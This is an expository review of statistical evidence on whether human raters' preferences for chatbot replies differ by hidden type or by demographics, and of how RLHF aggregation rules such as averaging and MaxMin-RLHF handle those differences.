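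The test sets its threshold for significance by shuffling the group labels. When the data are rankings, it keeps each person's ranking whole, because comparisons taken from one ranking aren't independent. Analysts should likewise keep each rater's votes together when they shuffle. Otherwise, a few raters with strong tastes could make two randomly chosen groups look significantly different. In rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, the test detected differences between men and women and between people under and over 30.

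Hidden types come without labels, so an analyst may group raters by their votes, but it is a mistake to then test the groups on the same votes. Even when raters vote at random, hard assignment can split them into two opposed groups, and a test on those votes would find a large difference. The analyst can avoid this by forming the groups from half of each rater's answers and testing them on the other half.

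### Counting types by how well they fit

A likelihood-ratio test compares a model with K types to one with K + 1, using twice the gain in log-likelihood as its statistic. Analysts normally compare it with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. This rule assumes that when the smaller model is true, each parameter of the larger model has a single correct value that isn't at the edge of its allowed range. Mixtures violate both conditions. If everyone belongs to one type, the share of a second type is zero, its lowest possible value, and the second type's reward function could be anything.

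Suppose an analyst already knows the second type's rewards and estimates only its share. If that type doesn't exist, the best-fitting share is zero about half the time, and so is the statistic. The correct 5 percent threshold is then 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. When the analyst also has to estimate the second type's rewards, the estimates fit chance patterns in the data, which raises the statistic. The usual threshold can therefore be too high or too low. A safer method is to simulate many datasets from the fitted K-type model, fit both models to each one, and see how often the simulated gain is at least as large as the real one.

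Information criteria replace the threshold with a penalty for each extra parameter. For the Bayesian information criterion, the penalty is (log N)/2 units of log-likelihood, where N is the number of observations. Suppose 1,000 raters each cast 20 votes and a reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 features. A second type adds 4,097 parameters, so if N is the number of raters, it has to raise the log-likelihood by 14,151. But a model that gives every vote a probability of one half has a log-likelihood of −13,863, and no model's log-likelihood can exceed zero. The criterion would therefore reject the second type no matter how different the raters were. The Akaike criterion's penalty is one unit per parameter, or 4,097 here, so the two criteria can easily disagree. The standard derivations of both also rely on the conditions that mixtures violate.

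Held-out prediction avoids these problems. The analyst fits personal rewards to some of each rater's answers and checks whether they predict the rest better than a pooled reward does. But real differences between raters can be too small to improve prediction much. Suppose half the raters pick the short reply 45 percent of the time and half pick it 55 percent of the time. With 1,000 raters and 20 answers each, the standard deviation of the raters' observed rates would be about 0.122, compared with 0.112 if every rater picked the short reply half the time. That gap is about four standard errors. Yet the analyst could identify a rater's type from 20 answers only 67 percent of the time, so personal predictions would be 51.7 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for pooled ones.

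### A test of shared tastes

Differences between people can show up very strongly when they answer the same questions many times. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalyzed an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. The null hypothesis is that everyone leans the same way on each comparison, although some people may lean more strongly. Under this hypothesis, for each snack j, the probability ρᵢⱼ that person i prefers it to the bar is either above ½ for everyone or below ½ for everyone.

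The test uses the best-fitting of the 2¹⁷ possible patterns of shared leanings. Under that pattern, anyone whose observed rate is on the wrong side of ½ gets a fitted rate of ½. A person who gives the "wrong" answer all ten times adds 20 log 2, or about 13.9, to the likelihood-ratio statistic. Because fitted rates can't cross ½, the usual chi-square rule doesn't apply here either, so Si chose a cautious threshold with 31 × 17 = 527 degrees of freedom, which is about 633 at the 0.1 percent level. The total statistic was 3,363.02, so the test firmly rejects shared tastes.

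The statistic is surprisingly large. Its maximum is about 3,535, which would require 15 people to disagree with the other 16 in every answer about every snack. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Twenty-six people never changed their answers about Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Sixteen of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and ten never did, while for M&M's they split 13 to 13. These answers alone add at least 319 to the statistic, well above the 5 percent threshold of about 81 for two snacks. As with any repeated question, people who remembered their earlier answers could inflate the statistic.

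Si also looked for signs of different tastes in vote totals alone. In another part of the experiment, 84 percent of people chose Kit Kat over M&M's and 58 percent chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks. From these figures, a Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function predicts that 88 percent would choose Kit Kat over Fruit Snacks, but only 61 percent did. The gap could arise because some people like chocolate and others like fruit, or because everyone found chocolate and fruit hard to compare. With only 31 people, part of the gap could also be chance.

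### Reward basis decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues looked for lasting tastes in people's choices between chatbot replies. In their model, rater u's reward for a reply is

rᵤ = eᵀV(w̄ + δᵤ)

where e is a list of 4,096 features from an existing reward model and V is the shared basis. Everyone has the same weights w̄, and δᵤ is rater u's departure from them. The fit minimizes the usual logistic loss plus two penalties,

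λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ (1/N) Σᵤ ‖Vδᵤ‖²

so the analyst can restrain the personal terms without restraining the shared ones. Setting every δᵤ to zero after fitting shows how much the personal terms contribute.

The Community Alignment sample included 200 raters who each had at least 50 usable comparisons in English. The median rater had 225. The PRISM sample included 1,029 raters, with a median of 15 test comparisons each. The Community Alignment test set consisted of whole conversation turns, so the model never trained on comparisons from a turn it was tested on.

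On Community Alignment, adding the personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. Changing or removing the penalty on the personal terms made no difference. Neither did restricting the analysis to the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices about as well as a reward fitted to another rater.

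They also fitted the model to 140 Community Alignment raters and then estimated personal terms for 60 new ones. The table shows accuracy on the new raters' other comparisons:

| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared reward only | With personal terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The original reward model scored 63.8 percent on the same comparisons. The shared reward scored higher, even for people who were not in its training data, but learning about each person did not raise the score further.

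This null result could mean that the method can't find personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data in which they had planted some. With 60 simulated raters, a rater's own reward was on average 40 points more accurate than another rater's. They then altered the PRISM data by choosing a direction in feature space, dividing raters into two groups with opposite tastes along it, and shifting the difference between each preferred and rejected reply to match. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted taste to 0.83 with it. Personal rewards reached 0.88, while a single reward for everyone reached 0.57.

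This control rules out a broken method, but the planted taste was very strong. The shift was half the typical length of the difference between two replies. If such differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the length, so the planted shift was about 32 times as large as that part. The only other strength reported was eight times stronger. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the method would find a mild preference for brevity.

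Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may have weaker tastes or tastes that the features represent differently. All the features came from one reward model, which was trained to predict typical preferences and so may have discarded details on which people differ. The test also averages over all prompts. If tastes matter on a tenth of them and personal terms add five points there, the overall gain is only half a point. The Community Alignment sample was limited to English, so it provides little evidence about differences between language communities.

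### Too few answers

Zhang and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons. That is enough to detect a strong taste on one simple dimension, as the planted signal confirms, but not to estimate several mild ones. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM raters correctly predicted 64 percent of the comparisons made by 278 others. Individual taste could account for some of the 36 percent it got wrong, but so could inconsistent answers.

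Scarce data is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where even raters with hundreds of comparisons gained nothing from personal terms.

### Careless raters and missing opinions

Raters may not have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for pairs of scores that one person had given to nearly identical material. In 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The paper also reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs, and that the average difference over all pairs was 23.7 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the others would have to differ by nearly 60 on average.

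One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. Since they selected these cases for being inconsistent, they can't use them to estimate how common inconsistency is.

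PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, includes prompts with the same meaning but different wording. About 71 percent of the ratings of these prompts differed by no more than 15 points between wordings, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Inattention is the simplest explanation for the inconsistencies, but it is incomplete. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that they depended on the wording and the type of content. However, someone who passes a few checks can still rush through a greeting.

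They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

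A rater's scores can be unstable even if their comparisons are stable. PRISM raters scored several replies at a time, so a rater could reasonably give the same greeting a 50 next to one set of alternatives and a 90 next to another without changing which reply they liked best. Moderate carelessness also wouldn't hide strong tastes. If a fifth of all answers were coin tosses, two types of rater who would otherwise pick the short reply 20 and 80 percent of the time would pick it 26 and 74 percent of the time. Carelessness alone could explain the null result only if most answers were random or the tastes were weak to begin with.

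### Replies that are too alike

Raters can't show that they prefer religious consolation if every reply they see is secular. Zhang and colleagues chose replies that expressed different values and used them to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41 percent of the human scores.

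Some of the spread among people is due to chance. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 would have concerned these two dimensions. If those were evenly divided between the two, and people picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular replies, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the participants' identifiers would show how much of the spread reflects lasting values.

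The evidence about the replies is more direct. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the ordinary way, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional reply. When they asked a model to write four replies that represented diverse values, 60 percent did. They then had GPT-4o choose replies according to a particular value and trained language models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones on that value only about half the time. With the diverse replies, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. These results show that PRISM's replies make even a perfectly deliberate preference hard to learn, although GPT-4o's choices aren't evidence of what people want.

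Similar replies could therefore explain why personal terms didn't help on PRISM. They are a poor explanation for the result on Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues collected that dataset with the diverse method.

### Signs of personal taste

A few studies of real people suggest that personal taste affects judgments of chatbot replies. In one, by Shenfeld and colleagues, volunteers mostly preferred replies adapted to them, although other people might have liked those replies just as much.

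People's stated needs give stronger results than their votes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of replies in which one fits a particular user's needs better. Reward models given no information about the user chose correctly 70 to 75 percent of the time, since some needs, such as clear structure, are nearly universal. With the user's actual criteria, accuracy was 98 to 99 percent. These criteria can clearly matter, but they came from needs that users had described, so the result doesn't show that anyone could infer them from comparisons.

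Another approach is to study only comparisons where personal taste is likely to matter. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps people with at least five comparisons, questions that GPT-4o-mini classifies as open to personal taste, and pairs of replies on which five automated judges disagree. This leaves 723 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. The filter should make personal taste easier to detect, but it probably also selects close calls, on which the same person might answer differently the next day. Asking these people some of the questions again would show how many of their disagreements last.

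## How much rater demographics explain

Developers can also sort raters by characteristics that the raters report, such as age, gender, race or country, instead of inferring types from votes. They know these characteristics before a person has rated anything, whereas they have to estimate a hidden type from that person's answers. Recorded groups also make a company easier to hold to account. Outsiders can check whether it recruited enough older people, but not whether it recruited enough members of an unnamed type that an algorithm found.

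Rater demographics also matter for fairness. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, simulated letting 100 Americans choose a language model for everyone. When all 100 were White, the chosen model tended to suit non-White participants less well than one chosen by a representative sample.

Some differences between demographic groups are large. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which someone proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 23 Black American raters, 70 percent called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of 25 White raters.

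### Four measures of a group difference

Researchers use several measures of how much a characteristic matters, and these can give very different impressions. Suppose each rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = average for the text + group effect + personal effect + noise

The personal effect is how far a rater consistently departs from the rest of their group. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 raters each score 20 texts from 1 to 5, and one group's ratings are 0.2 points higher on average. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the personal effect and 1 for the noise. The variances of the group effect, personal effect and noise are then 0.01, 0.25 and 1.

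| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Significance of the group coefficient | 0.2 / 0.0245 | 8.2 standard errors |
| Share of all variance, leaving out differences between texts | 0.01 / 1.26 | 0.8% |
| Share of the variance between raters | 0.01 / 0.26 | 3.8% |
| Reduction in typical error for a new rater | from 1.122 to 1.118 | 0.4% |

The group difference is real beyond reasonable doubt, but it hardly helps predict anyone's ratings. Recruiting more raters would make the difference more statistically significant without changing either share of the variance.

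One rating from the new person would reduce the typical error to 1.098, a larger reduction than from using the group label. After 20 ratings, the error would be 1.021, and adding the group label would lower it by only about 0.0001. Group labels are therefore most useful when a developer has no ratings from a person.

### Ratings of offense and safety

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by Americans recruited to match the population in sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,500 comments. A mixed-effects regression, which allowed each comment its own average, gave these differences:

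| Group | Compared with | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | 0.045 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | 0.038 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 | 0.078 |
| Aged 60–64 | Youngest group | +0.31 | 0.050 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 | 0.020 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 | 0.029 |

Black raters therefore scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters. The first four differences are statistically significant, but the standard errors are probably too small. The regression has no separate effect for each rater, so it treats 50 ratings from one person as nearly as informative as ratings from 50 different people.

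If personal effects accounted for a fifth of the remaining variance, as in the invented example, the true standard errors would be about 3.3 times as large (√(1 + 49 × 0.2)), and none of the differences would be significant at the 5 percent level. The correction would be smaller if personal effects were weaker.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, from which they infer that the original raters were probably White. But averages over more raters are less noisy. If a typical comment had six White raters and one Black rater, the raters' low overall agreement (0.29, where 1 is perfect) would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

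Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoid some of these problems in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 Americans and removed 19 for careless work. The other 104 all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, so differences between their ratings can't come from having seen different material. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

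Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, giving 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their model includes a personal effect for each rater. The table compares three groups with White raters of the same gender, age and education. A ratio above 1 means a greater tendency to call conversations unsafe. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the model's estimates, that a random member of the group is stricter than a random White rater.

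| Group | Reported ratio | 95% interval | Chance of being stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 | 81% |
| Black | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 | 54% |
| East Asian | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 | 31% |

The South Asian difference is large on all four measures. But the model has no term for country, so this difference probably combines the effects of race and of living in India.

The near-zero overall difference between Black and White raters is compatible with the lynching example, because a group can react strongly to particular content without being stricter in general. Older raters, for example, were less likely overall to call conversations unsafe, but more likely to do so for the lynching conversation. Chance could explain some of the gap between Black and White raters on that conversation, since a gap that large would appear in about seven of 350 conversations even if the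 groups had identical views, but the subject makes a real difference plausible.

By the paper's measure, demographics and the phase of data collection together explain 28 percent of the variance. Demographics alone probably explain less, because the third phase used new conversations, more of which were unsafe. Adding an effect for each rater and each conversation raises the figure to 60 percent. A model with only the rater and conversation effects reached 59 percent, although it seems to have included some additional raters who hadn't reported their race.

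### Predicting individual raters

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps predict their judgments once a model has learned from each rater's own judgments. They used 5,002 Americans' judgments of whether online comments were toxic, 111,780 in total and an average of 22 per person. Their baseline was a neural network with a separate final layer for each rater. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third added the same group layers but assigned raters to groups at random.

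The table shows each version's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments:

| Raters | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Real groups did no better than shuffled ones, and no difference was statistically significant. Groups based on education and sexual orientation didn't help significantly either. This is strong evidence that these demographic labels add little once a model has about 20 of a person's own answers, but it doesn't show how well the labels would predict a new person's answers.

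In a follow-up study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN, with a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict a person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

For new texts and familiar raters, demographics improved predictions, but the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For new raters, demographics barely improved predictions.

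The researchers explain the difference by showing that demographics had worked as a substitute for the number identifying each rater. The gains came mainly from raters whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared, while raters with common combinations gained little. Unique combinations can easily occur, since the categories in Pei and Jurgens's regression allow 360 combinations, more than the number of people who rated offensiveness.

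More favorable results for demographics come from Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their network contains several smaller networks, called experts. For each rating it activates two or three of them, depending on the text, the rater's demographics and a set of numbers learned for that rater. They compared its average error with that of five other methods:

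| Task | Ratings per rater | Test raters also in training data | Result for the expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient communication | 13 | 87% | Best, but tied when raters were grouped by gender |
| Toxicity | 30 | 40% | Best in every group |
| Offensiveness | 50 | 92% | Best, except when raters were grouped by race |
| Politeness | 50 | 91% | Tied for best by gender and education |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 350 | 85% | Worse than a fine-tuned Llama model |

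The model did best where each person had given fewer ratings, as we would expect from the invented example. But the tasks also differ in subject, size and how much raters agree, so we can't establish the cause from five datasets.

These wins don't clearly show that demographics help either. The model also learns about individual raters, many of whom appear in both the training and test data. Its closest rival had the same demographic information, so beating it shows that the model's design is better, not that the information helps. Shuffling the group labels, as in the 2023 study, would separate the effect of the demographic information from that of the design.

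The toxicity ratings in both studies came from the same source. Xu and colleagues used 17,172 raters and tested partly on new raters, while the 2023 study used 5,002 and tested only on raters seen in training. The results may be compatible, since small group effects could help predict new raters' ratings if the training data contain enough people to estimate them. The 2025 follow-up found almost no such benefit, but its largest dataset had only 1,481 raters.

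Demographics may also help more when the content concerns the group itself. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ raters tend to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters, and they expect larger gains from group labels on such data. They caution that their dataset used a broad notion of toxicity.

### Group averages and hidden types

The title of the 2023 study refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In the lynching example, despite the gap of 34 percentage points between the groups, guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right for only 32 of the 48 people, or 67 percent. Making the same guess for everyone would be right for at most 52 percent.

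A demographic group is a poor substitute for a type, whose members all share one reward function. If groups were types, people should agree much more within groups than across them. Aroyo and colleagues found no such consistent pattern. Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and White raters did by two others.

Demographics can explain little whether or not raters fall into hidden types. They would explain nothing if half of every group always preferred short replies and the other half long ones, or if everyone picked at random. Only the first population has types, and telling the two apart takes repeated answers from the same people.

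Raters' demographics can also help predict how much they will disagree about a text, as Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) found in *Everyone's Voice Matters*. A developer could use such predictions to decide which texts need more raters, without knowing how any of them will answer.

Using group labels to personalize a chatbot adds another difficulty, because the result depends on how the chatbot receives the label. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed a user's age, gender or race to seven language models in six ways, using names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. The models' average answers were similar across methods, but the differences between groups varied, with explicit statements producing larger differences than subtler cues.

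### From ratings to preferences

Most of this evidence concerns judgments of offense, toxicity or safety, which don't translate directly into preferences between replies. Suppose rater i scores the offensiveness of text a as

q(a) + sᵢ

where q(a) is the same for everyone and sᵢ is how strict the rater is. The difference between the rater's scores for two texts is q(a) − q(b), and the strictness cancels. If Black raters scored every comment 0.29 points higher than White raters did, both groups would still agree about which of two comments was worse. A group difference affects comparisons only if it varies with the content, as it seems to in the lynching example.

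The same applies to individuals. A model may use an identification number partly to learn that a rater gives high scores to everything. This would improve its predictions of that person's ratings without helping it predict which of two replies they prefer.

PRISM is closer to the question because its participants scored different replies to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often their replies beat others, and the rankings differed by region. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places among those in Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top models, so some of these regional shifts could be chance. Participants wrote their own prompts, so regions may differ in what people asked as well as in what they liked.

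The paper's main demographic regressions use gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion to predict whether a participant raised each of 22 topics, controlling for whether the instructions called for a controversial or value-laden subject. Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues.

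These associations are real, but they aren't differences in reward. They are more useful as a warning about methods such as EM-DPO, which assume that raters of every type see the same mix of prompts. Another regression in the paper explains only 6 percent of the variance in scores, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of demographics, because the regression's inputs are features of the replies, such as length and refusals.

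Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed about replies even when their prompts had the same meaning. In one cluster of prompts, the people asking whether God exists included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Data from each person may predict such choices better than group labels, although the evidence for personal taste in PRISM is mixed. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reached 70 percent accuracy for one participant using 50 of that person's own answers. To measure what demographics add, researchers could fit rewards with separate weights for each group, predict the choices of new raters, and repeat the test with shuffled group labels.

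## Choosing what to optimize when types differ

A developer who knows each type's reward function and share of the population still has to decide how a chatbot should behave, because one policy rarely suits everyone. Suppose 80 percent of people belong to one type and 20 percent to another, and the developer can choose among three policies. A type's regret under a policy is how much less reward it gets than it would under its favorite policy.

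| Policy | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A developer who maximizes the average chooses A. One who does the best for the worst-off type chooses C, and one who minimizes the largest regret chooses B. More data can't settle this disagreement, since every number in the table is already known.

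### The case for the average

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend the average with an argument about what can be learned from comparisons. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so a rule for combining the types should lead to the same policy whatever those constants are.

Let r be the list of all types' rewards for one reply, and let f combine them into a single number. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy depends on the differences in f between replies. Those differences have to stay the same when we add any list of constants c:

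f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = f(r₂) − f(r₁)

Setting c = −r₁ shows that ψ(r) = f(r) − f(0) satisfies ψ(r₂ − r₁) = ψ(r₂) − ψ(r₁). If f is continuous, only a weighted sum has this property, so f must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine function. (The formal proposition asks only that f always rank replies in the same order, which would also allow the exponential of a weighted sum. The proof needs the stronger requirement that the policy stay the same.)

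This argument leaves the choice of weights open. Weighting types by their shares counts everyone equally, and Shirali and colleagues think any other choice needs a strong justification. But they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice a social question rather than a purely technical one.

The average is also hard to learn. Shirali and colleagues extend the earlier impossibility result for anonymous votes to any continuous choice formula. In their short proof, they start with any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 1,000, and add indifferent people until the original members are one in a thousand. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly all the votes now come from people who choose at random.

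If the developer has pairs of comparisons by the same rater, an approximation becomes possible. Let Δ be one rater's difference in reward between two replies and Δ̄ its average over raters. Then

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ)

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The correction adds the second term and estimates the variance from how consistently raters choose. In a small simulation with three types, the correction moved the policy toward the options with the highest average reward.

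However, the variance doesn't measure skew, so the corrected formula always predicts an even split between two replies with the same average reward. In the earlier example, an option had a reward of 1 for 70 percent of people and −3 for the rest. Its average reward was −0.2, but the pooled model gave it 0.10. The correction raises that estimate to about 0.17, which is even further from the average.

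If the types are equally common and a panel with one member of each type judges every pair, an exact method can recover the average reward difference using only the judgments on which the panel is unanimous. Because σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) equals exp(Δ), the odds that a unanimous panel favors the first reply are the exponential of the sum of its members' reward differences. Suppose three types have differences of 4, −1 and −1.5. Two of the three prefer the second reply, but the average difference is 0.5 in favor of the first, and 82 percent of unanimous panels choose the first.

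About 6 percent of panels in this example would be unanimous, so the method discards about 94 percent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly on votes cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss function that would find the right policy with unlimited data must discard every panel that is not unanimous. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and replies only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to them. A developer can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model to each type, averaging their scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This takes more training and storage, and requires knowing who belongs to which type.

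They tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent of test pairs, and the trained policy's agreement from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. But they drew new votes for each pair until the three types agreed, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of discarding data. In the example above, reaching agreement would take 17 panels on average.

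### The case for the worst-off type

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, follows the egalitarian principle that a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off members. After fitting a reward function to each type, the training algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It computes the current policy's average reward for every type and finds the type with the lowest.
2. It updates the policy to raise that type's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

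The rule also has a defense that doesn't depend on egalitarian values. A developer may not know who will use the chatbot, and the users may differ from the raters. For any policy, the least favorable mix of users consists entirely of the worst-off type. Maximizing the lowest reward therefore also maximizes the average reward the developer can guarantee when the mix could be anything. If the developer knows that the mix will be 80 to 20, this defense no longer supports choosing C.

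In the GPT-2 experiment, where a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu2-7B on three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The first number in each cell is for the group that was the majority in the unbalanced data.

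| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that the minority's win rate improved by over 33 percent, which is the largest gain in the table, from 45.1 to 60.0. This figure seems to compare MaxMin-RLHF trained on evenly split groups with a single reward trained on groups in a ratio of 10 to 1, because the paper describes an even split for learning the two rewards and gives only one MaxMin result per pair. Against the single reward trained on an even split, the second group's gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains are suggestive at best.

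### When the worst-off type is small

The even split matters because a small type supplies little data for learning its reward function. If that type is also the worst off, MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy on the least accurate reward function. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's results got worse as its share fell, and the two groups did about equally well only when the minority made up at least about 20 percent of the raters.

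Their alternative keeps the MaxMin policy step but builds every group's reward from a shared basis, so the majority's data can help with whatever the groups have in common. They tested it on film reviews, where both groups valued brevity to some extent, and on math problems, where both valued correct answers. The table shows the average score that the minority's true reward function gave to the trained model's answers:

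| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared basis | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. The shared basis helped at every minority share on reviews, but on math it helped only when the minority was 10 percent or less. Mukherjee and colleagues' headline result is a gain of up to 20 percent in win rate, which they repeated in the 2026 conference version. That gain comes from math with a 5 percent minority, where the win rate against the policy trained on true rewards rose from 4.9 to 25.3 percent.

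The theory in the paper doesn't explain these gains. In the theory, each group's estimation error depends on the total amount of data from all groups. But a group's weights on the basis can be learned only from its own answers, so this can't hold for a group that has given just one answer.

The experiments also had only two groups, with 2 shared functions for reviews and 16 for math. A basis that large can contain each group's own reward function, so it is no more restrictive than fitting each group separately. The benefit probably comes from the training process. When a minority has given few answers, many reward functions fit them equally well, and a layer trained mostly on the majority's data may lead training to a better one.

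### Who is worst off?

The constants that Shirali and colleagues rely on cause a deeper problem for the worst-off rule. If we add 10 to all of the 20 percent's values in the opening example, they value A, B and C at 10, 14 and 15. Nobody's choices change, but the lowest values are now 10 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so the rule chooses A instead of C. We can't tell from comparisons which version is right, because they never show whether one type is better off than another.

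Every reward model has a zero point, so MaxMin-RLHF always finds a type with the lowest reward. Unless the developer chooses the zero deliberately, it depends on details of training, such as the starting parameters. One reasonable choice is to measure each type's gain over the starting model, but this protects people from losing what they already have, which isn't the same as helping the worst off. If the starting model behaves like policy A, any change makes the 80 percent worse off, so the rule selects A, while if it behaves like C, the rule selects C.

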